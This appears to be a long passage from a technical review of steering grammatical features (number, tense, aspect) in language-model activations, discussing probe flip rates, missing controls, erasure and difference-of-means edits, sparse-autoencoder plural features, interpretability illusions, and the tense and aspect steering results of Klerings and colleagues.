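The two scores also don't measure whether the edit changed only the inflection. A successful edit of *walked* should change its inflection and keep the lexeme *walk*, but a vector that changed *walked* into something like *tables* would get a perfect score for steering towards the plural. Running the paper's existing lexeme probes on the steered activations would have shown whether a probe could still identify the word.

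Flip rates can be high without a general signal for inflection. All the models already scored about 0.9 to 1.0 at the start of the network, where a probe can succeed largely by memorising words.

### The missing controls

The most basic control is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector usually has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, so at a λ of 1 it would probably change few of the probe's labels. If the steering vector changes many more, its direction matters.

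At high values of λ, a random vector's flip rate could come closer to the steering vector's. Suppose the overall average activation is ten times as long as the typical gap between two categories. The appendix formula with a λ of 100 subtracts 99 times that average, so the steering vector would be roughly 990 gaps long. A random vector of that length would move an activation by about 15 gaps along a direction the probe uses, enough to give nearly every word the same label. The flip rate would be about 0.64 if that label were "singular" and 0.995 if it were "superlative", with an average of 0.875 across the eight possible labels. A flip rate of 0.98 is therefore much less impressive at a λ of 100 than at a λ of 1, and each value of λ needs its own random control.

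A stricter score would count only the words that receive the target label. A random vector can produce a high flip rate by giving every word the same label, but that label would be the target only about one time in eight.

To test whether the flip rate is specific to grammar, a researcher could compute steering vectors for the arbitrary labels in Hewitt and Liang's control task in the same way as for inflection. If these vectors flipped a probe trained on those labels just as often, the flip rate would not be evidence of anything specific to grammar. That result seems likely in the first layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where a linear probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, and less likely in the middle layers.

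If the same words supply the class averages and the probe's training data, the vector and the probe can also pick up the same chance patterns in the sample. Researchers could avoid this by computing the vector from one set of lexemes and training the probe on another. A high flip rate would then show that the edit generalises to new words, but not that the model uses the direction, because the same arithmetic applies to a second linear probe that separates the classes.

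Finally, researchers should check that the steered activations resemble natural ones. With the appendix formula, they probably do not when λ is large. If a word's activation is close to the overall average, a λ of 5 subtracts four times that average, leaving the activation near −3 times the average, plus a shift towards the target category. A λ of 100 leaves it near −98 times the average. If λ instead multiplies the difference between two categories, a value of 100 moves the activation by 100 times that difference, far beyond any ordinary word of the target category.

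A simple check is to compare each steered activation's length with the lengths of natural activations from the target category, and to measure its distance from the nearest one. Another is to train a classifier to distinguish steered activations from natural ones. If the classifier does this easily, the probe is labelling a kind of input it wasn't trained on, so its labels are hard to interpret.

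Flip rates that passed all these checks would be much more convincing evidence about the activations. Researchers would still have to run the steered activation through the remaining layers and measure the output to find out whether the edit affects the model.

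## When does editing a grammatical feature change the next word?

Editing a noun's number changes the next verb only if the model still uses the edited copy of that information to choose the verb. At one layer of BERT, reversing number in the activations made the model choose the wrong verb in about 85% of test sentences. The same kind of edit a few layers later had no effect, although probes can still detect the noun's number there.

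Most of the evidence comes from subject-verb agreement, as in *the men in the park are*. The verb is plural only because *men* is plural, so a researcher can edit the number feature inside the model and see whether *is* becomes more probable than *are*.

### Scoring an edit with "is" and "are"

The simplest score counts how often the model gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. If an edit erases number, accuracy should fall to about 50%, which is chance. If an edit swaps singular and plural, accuracy should fall towards 0%. A drop to 50% shows that the model's choice of verb depended on the erased information. Accuracy has to fall well below 50% to show that the edit gave the model the opposite number.

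Counting correct verbs hides how far the probabilities moved. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a set of 29 grammatical tests for comparing editing methods, used the log odds-ratio instead. For an edit from plural to singular, it is:

log odds-ratio = ln( P(are)/P(is) before the edit × P(is)/P(are) after the edit )

Suppose that *are* has a probability of 0.20 and *is* has 0.02 before the edit. If the edit changes them to 0.05 and 0.10, the log odds-ratio is ln(10 × 2), or about 3.0, and *is* becomes more probable than *are*. If the edit changes them to 0.10 and 0.04 instead, the log odds-ratio is ln(10 × 0.4), or about 1.4, but *are* is still more probable. A positive score can therefore mean that the edit shifted the probabilities in the intended direction without changing which verb is more probable.

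Neither score detects an edit that damages the model. If *is* ends up with a probability of 0.0002 and *are* with 0.0001, the edit counts as a success, although both verbs are now very unlikely.

### From erasing number to reversing it

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed the erasure test that later studies of grammatical number built on. They repeatedly trained a probe for a property and removed the probe's direction from BERT's activations, then checked whether BERT could still predict the word at that position. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

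They did not test number, but their results show how large the gap can be between what a model encodes and what it uses. In the main experiment, they edited the last layer. BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before the edit was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy after erasing the property | BERT's accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
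| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was erased. BERT may use the information in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word to be predicted and erased phrase boundaries from each layer in turn, erasing them from the middle layers affected predictions most.

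Lasri and colleagues applied the same method to number. They found that erasing number from the subject noun harmed agreement only up to layer 8, while erasing it at the position of the hidden verb harmed agreement only after layer 9. The verb's position starts with no information about number, because BERT sees the same placeholder whichever verb is missing. Probes detected more and more information about number there over the first seven layers.

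Erasure can show that a model uses number, but steering requires writing a new value. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried to do this in BERT. They trained a series of probes on the activations of 4,000 subject nouns, which gave them up to eight directions for number, and then computed:

new activation = old activation − α × (the part of the activation along the number directions)

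An α of 1 erases grammatical number. An α of 2 reverses the sign of the number component, so a value of 3 becomes −3. The strongest results came from eight directions and an α of 5, which turns a value of 3 into −12. The test sentences had a clause between subject and verb, such as *the author that the teachers admire is happy*.

| Edit | Correct choice of *is* or *are* |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
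| Layer 8, every token | 15.4% |
| Layer 8, subject noun only | 57.5% |
| Layers 10–12, directions from subject nouns | No effect |
| Layer 12, verb position, directions from that position | 7.6% |

The edit at layer 8 did much more than confuse BERT, since confusion alone would have left accuracy near 50%. It was also specific to number. BERT did not get worse at predicting words other than nouns and verbs when the edit was applied to them, whereas the same edit along eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 53. Hao and Linzen found similar results in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

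Neither BERT experiment used a difference of means. Arora and colleagues did, in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took pairs such as *the author near the senators* and *the authors near the senators*, and exchanged only the part of the activation that lay along one direction *a*, scaled to length 1:

new activation = old activation + (other sentence's activation · a − old activation · a) × a

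They found each direction from 400 examples and tested it on 100 others. To get one score per method, they took the best token position at each layer and averaged over the layers. These are the scores for Pythia-70M on that sentence type:

| Source of the direction | Log odds-ratio | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | Almost none |
| Difference of means | 4.20 | About 67-fold |
| Linear probe | 4.66 | About 106-fold |
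| Trained to switch the verb | 5.83 | About 340-fold |
| Whole activation exchanged | 4.96 | About 143-fold |

This is good evidence that a difference of means can change the next word and not just a probe's label. The random direction had almost no effect, and the difference of means did nearly as well as exchanging the entire activation. But the score uses the best position at each layer, so it does not show that editing the noun works at every layer. The exchange also sets the activation to a value from a real sentence, while adding a steering vector with a large α does not.

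### The plural features that control the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the individual features that carry grammatical number from noun to verb. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention and MLP outputs of each of Pythia-70M's six layers, and on the embedding matrices of Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. An embedding matrix stores each token's starting vector, before context affects it.

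The researchers used pairs of sentence openings that differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, such as *the man in the park* and *the men in the park*. To remove the plural, they gave a feature on *men* the value it had on *man*. To add the plural, they gave the feature on *man* the value it had on *men*.

They scored edits on 367 pairs of verb forms, averaging the logarithm of the singular form's probability divided by the plural form's. They did not rely on *is* and *are* alone because an edit could make *is* more probable for reasons unrelated to number, such as by making forms like *is walking* more likely. Rare verbs get less weight because the model's probabilities for them are noisy. For instance, after *the dogs that the cat sees*, Pythia-70M gives *shoots* a probability of 0.00007 and the correct *shoot* only 0.00005. The score also penalises edits that change how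 likely the model is to produce a verb at all, to avoid counting damage as success.

To express the size of an effect, they computed:

strength = (score after the edit − score before) ÷ (other sentence's score − score before)

A strength of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it had the same effect as replacing the noun. The table gives the strongest embedding feature in each model.

| Model | Noun that the verb must match | Removing the plural | Adding the plural |
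|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | *the **men** in the park* | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-70M | *the **men** that the dog sees* | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Pythia-70M | *the man that the **dogs*** | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | *the **men** in the park* | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | *the **men** that the dog sees* | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | *the man that the **dogs*** | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *the **men** in the park* | 0.33 | 0.67 |
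| Llama-3.1-8B | *the **men** that the dog sees* | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | *the man that the **dogs*** | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Editing one feature out of thousands can therefore have between a fifth and all of the effect of changing the noun. But an edit with a strength below 1 does not always switch the verb. If the two sentences' scores are equally far from zero on opposite sides, the strength must exceed 0.5 to make the other verb form more probable. By that standard, removing Llama's main plural feature in *the men in the park* would usually leave *are* more probable than *is*.

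Edits had the strongest effects when the noun was the last word, as in *the man that the dogs*. The model predicts the verb directly from that token, so attention does not have to carry number information to another token.

Pythia-70M has several plural features in its embeddings. One responds most to people (*men*, *teachers*, *voters*), another to objects (*lamps*, *trucks*, *wires*), and a third to words connected with art and religion (*poems*, *saints*, *churches*). A difference of means would blend these into one vector, and the blend would depend on which nouns the researcher chose.

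Solinsky and Pakhomov traced how plural information gets from the noun to the verb when other words separate them. Changing one plural feature on the noun accounted for about 75% of the change in a feature at the last token that promotes plural verbs. A single attention head, one of several parallel units within an attention layer, carried about 56% of the signal. At the end of the network, plural information worked mainly by suppressing a feature that favours singular verbs by default, and less by directly promoting plural verbs.

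A probe for number could use any of these noun features, as well as the ones mentioned earlier that mark plural nouns without affecting the verb.

### Is only the plural marked?

Linguists call a form "marked" if it carries an extra sign that the other form lacks, such as the *-s* in *dogs*. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models represent number similarly, using features to mark the plural and treating the singular as the default. Nearly all the noun features they found were high for plurals and low for singulars. The exceptions were a few features in Pythia-70M's longest test sentences and one in Llama.

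The sparse autoencoder alone could produce this pattern. Its training discourages negative feature values, so a plural feature cannot turn negative to mark a singular noun. Solinsky and Pakhomov reason that a marked singular would therefore need its own feature, and they rarely found one. But a more general feature could include the singular instead.

Suppose that a model represents number symmetrically, with two values per word, one for being a noun and one for number. Singular nouns are (1, −1) and plural nouns are (1, 1). An autoencoder can describe both kinds with two features that never go negative:

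- "noun" = (1, −1)
- "plural" = (0, 2)

A singular noun needs only the "noun" feature, while a plural noun needs both "noun" and "plural". This makes the singular look like the default, although the model represents singular and plural as equal opposites. The autoencoder could have used "noun" = (1, 1) and "singular" = (0, −2) instead, but that would require more active features on average, because singular nouns are more common than plural ones. The shortage of singular features is therefore weak evidence about how the model represents number.

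The effects of the edits are better evidence. Removing and adding a feature move the activation by the same distance in opposite directions, and the formula divides both effects by the same gap. If the rest of the network responded linearly, the two strengths would be equal. In Pythia-70M, removal was two to four times as strong as addition. The autoencoder's restriction to non-negative values cannot explain this difference, but a default to singular verbs could. If it takes several plural features to override that default, removing one may restore *is*, while adding one may not produce *are*.

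Llama shows the opposite pattern, with addition stronger than removal in all three sentence types. The results are therefore consistent across the three models only for the evidence that the autoencoder could have created.

Another observation about Pythia-70M, made without an autoencoder, supports a special role for the plural. The model has more trouble after *the lawyers that the minister*, where the earlier, competing noun is plural, than after *the lawyer that the ministers*, where it is singular.

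BERT seems to encode the singular as a nonzero value. When the subject was the only clue to number, Hao and Linzen's edit brought accuracy close to zero, so it must have reversed the number of both singular and plural subjects. With an α of 5, the edit multiplies the number values by −4, so singular nouns with values of zero would have stayed the same and kept their singular verbs. However, an activation of zero need not mean "no number", so this result does not rule out a default singular in BERT's later processing.

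A fairer test would use a difference of means in both directions on the same sentences. The singular-to-plural vector is the negative of the plural-to-singular vector, so the method would not bias the result toward either direction. If plural-to-singular edits still had a larger effect, the asymmetry would come from the model rather than the method.

### Why the probe can change while the verb does not

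Steering with a difference of means nearly always changes a linear probe's label, but the model's predicted verb might not change to match. Several explanations for this come from the agreement experiments, and each has direct evidence, at least for number in BERT.

Later layers may use a different direction from the one the probe found. When Hao and Linzen reversed directions learned from subject nouns in layers 10 to 12, BERT's verb predictions did not change, even when they edited every token. Directions learned at the verb's position did control the verb. Checking only the probe would make the first edit look successful.

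An edit may also fail because it applies a noun's number vector to a verb, or the reverse, when BERT encodes number separately for the two. Lasri and colleagues found that their probes' directions for nouns and verbs were roughly opposite in the first six layers and close to a right angle in later ones. Adding a noun's plural vector to a verb would therefore do little in the later layers, and in the early layers it might make the verb look more singular. Training one probe on both nouns and verbs does not solve the problem, because although such a probe read number almost perfectly, erasing its directions harmed agreement mainly at the noun and had little effect at the verb.

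An edit may also come too late, because attention may already have copied number to another token. To test this in BERT, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention over ranges of layers. Blocking only the verb position's attention to the noun reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Blocking every token's attention to the noun reduced it by up to 40 points, with the largest drop when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Much of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words in the sentence. Number spreads even more widely in Pythia-70M. In long sentences with a plural subject, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that promotes plural verbs on every token of the clause after the subject. This can cause mistakes. After *the boys that the mother*, the verb should match *mother*, and removing the feature from the last token made singular verbs more probable.

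Finally, the sentence may contain a second clue to the subject's number. In *the author that admires the teachers is happy*, both *author* and *admires* show that the subject is singular. Hao and Linzen found that editing *author* alone or both words had no effect in such sentences, because BERT had spread the information to other positions. In sentences like *the author that the teachers admire is happy*, where only *author* gives the subject's number, editing that word in layers 0 to 6 reversed the number of nearly every verb.

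A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret. The model may not use the feature, or the researcher may have chosen the wrong direction, token or layer, or missed a copy of the feature.

### Steering without a readable answer

An edit can also change the output even when the answer is hard to find in the activations. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task without an instruction or examples in the prompt. Each vector was the difference between the mean activations for two sets of prompts, one with 15 correct examples of a task, such as finding a word's antonym, and the other with 15 incorrect ones.

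Nadaf used the logit lens to look for the answer inside the model. This method applies the model's last step, which turns activations into next-token probabilities, to an activation from an earlier layer. Unlike a probe, it needs no training. The study covered 12 tasks in six models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, or 72 combinations. A method counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. For nearly all tasks, the logit lens was counted as correct if the answer was among its ten most probable tokens.

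| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens found the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens did not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The two grammatical tasks, turning a word into its past tense and into its plural, were among the 58 in every model. Steering accuracy was 82 to 98% for the past tense and 85 to 100% for the plural. The mismatches came from other tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced a country's capital up to 88% of the time, but the logit lens found it at most 5.6% of the time.

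Nadaf suggests that the vectors encode an instruction, such as "give the capital", and that the model works out the answer in later layers. This is consistent with the timing in Llama, where the vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8 but answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. The past-tense and plural vectors also did not resemble their answers. When Nadaf applied the logit lens to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly meaningless fragments.

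"Not decodable", however, means only that the logit lens did not recover the answer. The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the last layer's format, so a trained probe might still recover the answer, or the instruction. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. For most tasks, the steered model was scored correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but the logit lens was scored only on the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the same next-token prediction as the model, yet even after steering it recovered the capital in at most 7.8% of cases in Llama. The steered model probably often wrote something else first and the capital a token or two later.

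### Can an edit use a pathway that is normally inactive?

Even if an edit switches *are* to *is*, the model may not use the edited direction when it processes ordinary sentences. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when an edit combines two directions. One varies with the feature but has no effect on the output. The other is "dormant", meaning that it could affect the output but normally does not vary.

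Suppose a noun's activation has only two numbers, and is (−1, 0) if the noun is singular and (1, 0) if it is plural. Later layers don't use the first number, but raising the second would make the model choose a plural verb.

Exchanging either number between the two sentences does nothing, because the first doesn't affect the verb and the second is the same in both. Exchanging only the part along the diagonal, the direction in which both numbers rise together, moves the singular noun by (1, 1), from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Its second number is now 1, so the model predicts a plural verb. This edit activates a pathway that played no part in the original sentences, even though it seems to have found the model's representation of grammatical number.

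Makelov and colleagues found such cases in two other tasks, recalling facts and working out which person a sentence refers to. They also described a case where this kind of edit did identify the right direction. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also cover explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. One can split almost any useful direction into a part that later layers ignore and a part that they use, so finding an ignored part is only weak evidence of an illusion.

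The agreement experiments suggest that the risk depends on how researchers find the direction. One warning sign is that editing a single direction has a larger effect than exchanging the whole activation, as in the example. In *CausalGym*, this happened with the directions trained to switch the model's output. For Pythia-70M, their average log odds-ratio across all 29 tasks was 7.60, compared with 2.81 for exchanging the whole activation and 2.12 for the difference of means.

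Arora and colleagues also ran a control in which the correct next words were arbitrary. The model had to predict *dog* where the sentence called for *he*, and *give* where it called for *she*. No model has a normal mechanism for making these substitutions, but edits along the trained directions could often force them. Subtracting each method's score on the control removed the advantage of training. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained directions then scored 2.48, compared with 2.85 for the difference of means and 3.79 for linear probes. The trained directions even had an effect in a network with random weights, which cannot contain a mechanism for grammar.

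Solinsky and Pakhomov found a related case in Pythia-70M. Raising one feature on the last token of openings like *the man that the dog sees* strongly promoted plural verbs. But in unedited sentences, the feature followed the number of *dog*, not *man*, so the model was not using it to make the verb agree with *man*. They concluded that a feature should be credited with a role in agreement only if its values also differ clearly between ordinary singular and plural sentences.

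A difference of means is less prone to this problem because it contains only what differs on average between the two classes. In the two-number example, it would be (2, 0), which leaves the dormant number unchanged and has no effect on the verb. If a difference of means switches the verb at a moderate strength, the model probably responds to something that normally varies with grammatical number. This inference is weaker when α is very large, because the edit can then push the activation into a range where later layers respond in ways they never do to ordinary text.

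## When does steering change the tense or aspect of whole generated sentences?

Steering usually changes the tense of a whole sentence when the task is open-ended. It is less reliable for aspect, and it often fails when the prompt calls for a different form. Klerings and colleagues, in the main study of this question, report success rates from 18% to 96%, depending on the task and the property.

Writing a sentence differs from choosing one verb because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If an edit makes the model write *was* instead of *is*, the model will usually continue in the past tense without further steering. A wrong word also stays in the input, so one error can disrupt the rest of the sentence.

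### Three writing tasks

Klerings and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two models that their developers trained to follow instructions. The test sentences came from a different source than the training sentences. There were 281 of them, about 90 per tense and 70 per aspect, all from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests for language models. The researchers gave the models three tasks:

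- Free sentence: the model responds to one of 83 prompts such as *Generate a single sentence*.
- Repetition: the prompt shows two sentences, each followed by an exact copy, and then a third sentence for the model to copy.
- Temporal translation: the prompt shows two sentences, each followed by a version in another tense or aspect, and then a third sentence to convert. For example, *I have been walking through the park* becomes *I have walked through the park*.

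The last two are few-shot tasks, whose prompts include worked examples. For these, the researchers kept only sentences that the unsteered model handled correctly and that did not already have the target form. This left 211 test cases for aspect and 191 for tense.

The main experiments edited the last token's activation at one layer, at every generation step. The models always output the most probable next token, so any difference between the steered and unsteered sentences came from the edit, not from chance.

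### What counts as success

Klerings and colleagues used a probe to label the tense and aspect of each finished sentence. They then computed four measures:

| Measure | Share of all outputs that... |
|---|---|
| Steering success | have the target tense or aspect |
| Degenerate rate | lack a verb or repeat themselves too much |
| Efficacy | have the target property and are not degenerate |
| Steering selectivity | meet both conditions for efficacy and keep the other property unchanged |

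Suppose a researcher steers 100 sentences towards the past and 80 come out in the past tense. If 10 of those are degenerate, efficacy is 70%. If 40 of the remaining 70 keep their original aspect, selectivity is 40%, because both measures are out of all 100 sentences.

For free sentences, steering had an efficacy of 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen for tense, and 66% and 51% for aspect. The few-shot tasks were harder, with efficacy ranging from 18% for aspect in both models to 73% for tense in Qwen.

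These are best-case figures, because for each task and method the researchers tried hundreds of combinations of layer and strength and reported the one with the highest efficacy. They do not describe using a separate set of prompts to choose the setting, so the rates would probably be somewhat lower on new prompts.

The free-sentence rates may also include sentences that needed no change. If a researcher aims for each of the three tenses equally often and counts every match, an edit that does nothing scores 33%, because every unsteered sentence already has some tense. With four aspects, it scores 25%. Klerings and colleagues mention removing such cases only for the few-shot tasks, and in one of their examples of steering towards the past, the unsteered sentence is already in the past tense.

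This hardly matters for tense, where the results are far above 33%, but it could matter for aspect. Rescaling the aspect results so that doing nothing counts as 0% would reduce Llama's 66% to about 55% and Qwen's 51% to about 35%.

### Why aspect is harder than tense

The models represent aspect clearly enough for a probe to detect it. On the test sentences, the best probes had F1 scores of 0.98 for aspect and 1.0 for tense. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a classifier finds with the share of its answers that are right.) So the difficulty must come mainly from generating the new form.

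One possible reason is that the first word of an English verb phrase determines the tense in all twelve combinations of tense and aspect, while aspect often depends on later words. *Drives*, *is driving* and *has driven* are present; *drove*, *was driving* and *had driven* are past; and every future form starts with *will*. After *has*, the model can still write *driven* or *been driving*, and after *will*, all four aspects are possible.

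Changing the tense may therefore take one correct choice, while changing the aspect can take two or three. If steering got each choice right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get two right 64% of the time and all three right 51% of the time. Klerings and colleagues did not test this explanation, but comparing efficacy for short forms like *is driving* and long ones like *has been driving* could test it.

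### Why the prompt can resist the edit

In the repetition task, the model might have to copy *I jumped into the lake* while the researcher steers it towards the future tense. The prompt contains the word *jumped* and two examples of exact copying, so everything except the steering vector favours the past tense.

The vector also changes only part of the computation. The researchers edited the last token's activation at one layer and left the words *I jumped into the lake* unchanged. In later layers, attention can still copy information about the original verb from those words back into the residual stream.

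This could make an edit fail. Suppose that a model chooses only between *is* and *was*, always picks the more probable word, and is steered so that the score of *was* rises by 4 relative to *is*. In a free sentence, *is* might start with a lead of 1. Steering then puts *was* ahead by 3, which gives it a probability of about 95%. If copying gives *is* a lead of 6, the same edit leaves *is* ahead by 2, and *was* has a probability of only about 12%. The model then writes *is*, just as it would have without steering.

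A stronger edit could overcome the larger lead, but it would also put more pressure on every other word in the sentence.

### Which tokens to edit

Klerings and colleagues also tested editing only certain tokens. In one example, they steered Llama towards the past in both few-shot tasks. For repetition, the prompt contained *He is crying* and *We were having dinner*, each followed by a copy, and then *It is snowing*. For temporal translation, the examples changed past sentences to present ones, and the last sentence was *It was snowing*. Without steering, the correct answer in both tasks is *It is snowing*.

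| Edited tokens | Repetition | Temporal translation |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt's last sentence | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Only the last of those verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The end of that sentence | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The final token of the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| The last token at every step of writing | It was a day... | It was a year... |
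| The written token just before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| The first verb token the model writes | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All verb tokens the model writes | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

Steering worked best at the token just before the verb, here *It*. The model uses the activation at *It* to choose the next word, so editing that activation makes the model write *was*. Steering then stops, and the model completes the sentence with *snowing*.

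Editing at the verb itself is too late to change its tense, because the model has already written *is* by the time it processes that word. The edit can affect only the words that follow, and *snowing* is the same in both tenses.

Steering at every step also produces *was*, but the vector keeps pushing the activation towards the past after the tense is settled. Where the model should output *snowing*, it outputs *a day* or *a year* instead, probably because the extra push outweighs the signal to copy the verb.

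Steering at the final token of the prompt is too early, because the model is choosing *It* at that point, and *It* has no tense. Later tokens can still attend to the edited activation, but in this example its influence was too weak to change the verb.

Editing the prompt worked only for repetition, and only when the researchers edited every verb token. When they edited just the last one, the earlier tokens still carried the present tense. Klerings and colleagues suggest that prompt edits fail in temporal translation because the task requires more complex grammatical reasoning, but this example has a simpler explanation. The verb in the prompt, *was snowing*, is already past, and the task is to turn past into present. The correct answer is therefore still in the present tense after an edit that makes the verb "more past".

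The researchers tested only two target tenses, with three sentences per task, because they had to label the grammatical role of each token. The results therefore indicate what can happen, but not how often. They still raise doubts about the main experiments, which steered at every step, as was done to produce *It was a day*. Steering once, just before the verb, might have worked better for tense.

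A single edit might not work as well for aspect as for tense. It could lead the model to write *has*, but the model would still have to choose between *driven* and *been driving* without steering. Free writing also requires knowing when a verb is about to come, and Klerings and colleagues call for methods that find the right position automatically.

### Adding the target or subtracting the source

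When Klerings and colleagues subtracted the vector for the old tense as well as adding the one for the new tense, performance in the few-shot tasks fell by an average of 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. They do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative losses. If efficacy started at 50%, for example, Qwen's loss would leave it at 37.5% on the first reading and about 44% on the second.

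Subtraction also reduced selectivity. Removing only the existing source component mostly avoided both losses but was not clearly better than adding the target alone.

The researchers suspect that full subtraction changes the activation too much. If the two vectors are equally long and at right angles, subtracting one as well as adding the other makes the edit about 41% longer. Lowering the strength to bring the edit back to its original length makes the part that adds the new tense about 29% smaller.

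The paper gives conflicting accounts of what follows if the source and target directions are at right angles. In one passage, it says that if they were truly at right angles, removing the source should help by eliminating conflicting information. In its conclusion, it says that removal has no benefit because they are nearly at right angles. A right angle guarantees only that removing the source leaves the amount of target unchanged. Whether removal helps depends on how later layers respond when both signals are present.

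### Topic shift, repetition and loss of fluency

Steering can give a sentence the right tense but also change its meaning. When Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the past in the repetition task, *He has thought about this* became *He had not thought about anything else*. The tense is correct and the aspect is unchanged.

Freely generated sentences changed more, and different prompts often led to the same few topics. In the three examples shown, steering towards the present always produced a 25-year-old's self-introduction. Steering towards the past produced text about a sunny wedding day for two of the prompts, and steering towards the future produced text about a new school policy for two. If this pattern holds for all 83 prompts, they amount to far fewer than 83 independent tests.

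To measure topic shift, the researchers used BERTScore, which matches each token in one text to the most similar token in another and averages the similarities. They compared steered and unsteered sentences, using only cases where steering had succeeded:

| Task | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Free sentence | 0.56 |
| Repetition | 0.69 |
| Temporal translation | 0.77 |

The order makes sense, because the few-shot prompts specify the content of the sentence and the free prompts do not. The absolute values are harder to interpret, because even a perfect change of tense replaces a word or two and so lowers the score. The researchers also give no score for pairs of unrelated sentences, so it is unclear how close 0.56 is to a complete change of topic.

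Most of the best settings raised perplexity, the measure of fluency, only slightly. The relative change was below 10 in 8 of 14 settings for Llama and 11 of 14 for Qwen, though the paper does not explain whether 10 means 10% or a tenfold increase. Repetition had some much larger increases, and the quality of Qwen's free sentences collapsed under steering for aspect, where efficacy was also only 51%.

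To catch repetition, they limited the repeated share of a sentence to 25% for single tokens, 30% for two-token sequences and 20% for four-token sequences. They also required a diversity score above 0.5, which they calculated by multiplying the unrepeated shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences.

These limits catch a model that is stuck in a loop, but they may also reject normal sentences. In one of the present-tense examples, a woman gives the number of years she has been a vegetarian and then, in almost the same words, the number she has been a vegan. Six of the full sentence's 21 words, or 29%, repeat an earlier word. If the researchers calculated repetition this way, this fluent sentence, which they present as a successful edit, would count as degenerate.

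Klerings and colleagues found that letting the model choose its words with some randomness had no consistent effect on steering efficacy or degeneration.

Similar problems occur outside grammar. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) used differences of means to steer the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries in 13 models. As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that fit the target property, then repeated words associated with it. Larger models tolerated stronger steering. The models invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, which suggests that steering style damages content less. The same may not hold for tense, even if tense is closer to style, because a free prompt has no source article to constrain the content.

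### Why steering tense also changes aspect

Selectivity averaged below 50%, even at the settings with the highest efficacy. Klerings and colleagues conclude that steering tense often affects aspect, and vice versa, although their directions are almost at right angles.

The selectivity figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because outputs that fail to reach the target also lower it. Where efficacy was 18%, selectivity could not have been higher than 18%, even if the edits never affected the other property. Dividing selectivity by efficacy would give a more useful number, the share of successful edits that left the other property unchanged. In the earlier example with 100 sentences, selectivity was 40%, but 40 of the 70 successful edits, or 57%, kept their aspect.

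The same overlap in the definitions also weakens their finding that the most effective methods are the most selective. Some correlation is bound to appear when one measure is a subset of the other.

Some interference is real, though, and the training data do not easily explain it. They contained 348 sentences per tense and 261 per aspect, exactly the totals that 87 sentences for each of the twelve tense-aspect combinations would give. If the researchers balanced the data that way, every tense had the same mix of aspects, so there was no surplus of simple past examples (like *drove*) that would make the past vector also push sentences towards the simple aspect.

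A likelier cause is that a tense vector does not specify which form of the new tense to use. To move *has thought* into the past and keep its aspect, the model has to write *had thought*, but *thought*, *was thinking* and *had been thinking* are also past. A vector that is neutral about aspect can therefore still lead to one of these forms, especially if the model gives that form a higher probability than *had thought* in context.

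Topic shift makes this worse. When *The sun was setting* becomes a 25-year-old's self-introduction, the new sentence has its own verbs, and their aspect need not match the original's.

The tense and aspect directions are also only approximately orthogonal. The often-quoted cosine similarity of 0.02 comes from one pair of contrasts, future minus past and progressive minus perfect. The average over all such pairs, at the layers that worked best for steering, was 0.045 in Llama and 0.118 in Qwen. If the steering vectors overlap to the same degree, a tense edit of length 100 in Qwen moves the activation by about 12 along the aspect contrast. That is a small share of the edit, but it could matter when the edit is large. Later layers may also respond to a large edit in ways that mix tense and aspect.

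### How to score the grammar of generated text

Klerings and colleagues fed each finished sentence back into the unedited model before probing it, so the probe's label could change only if the text did. This makes their test much stronger than Li and Subramani's flip rates.

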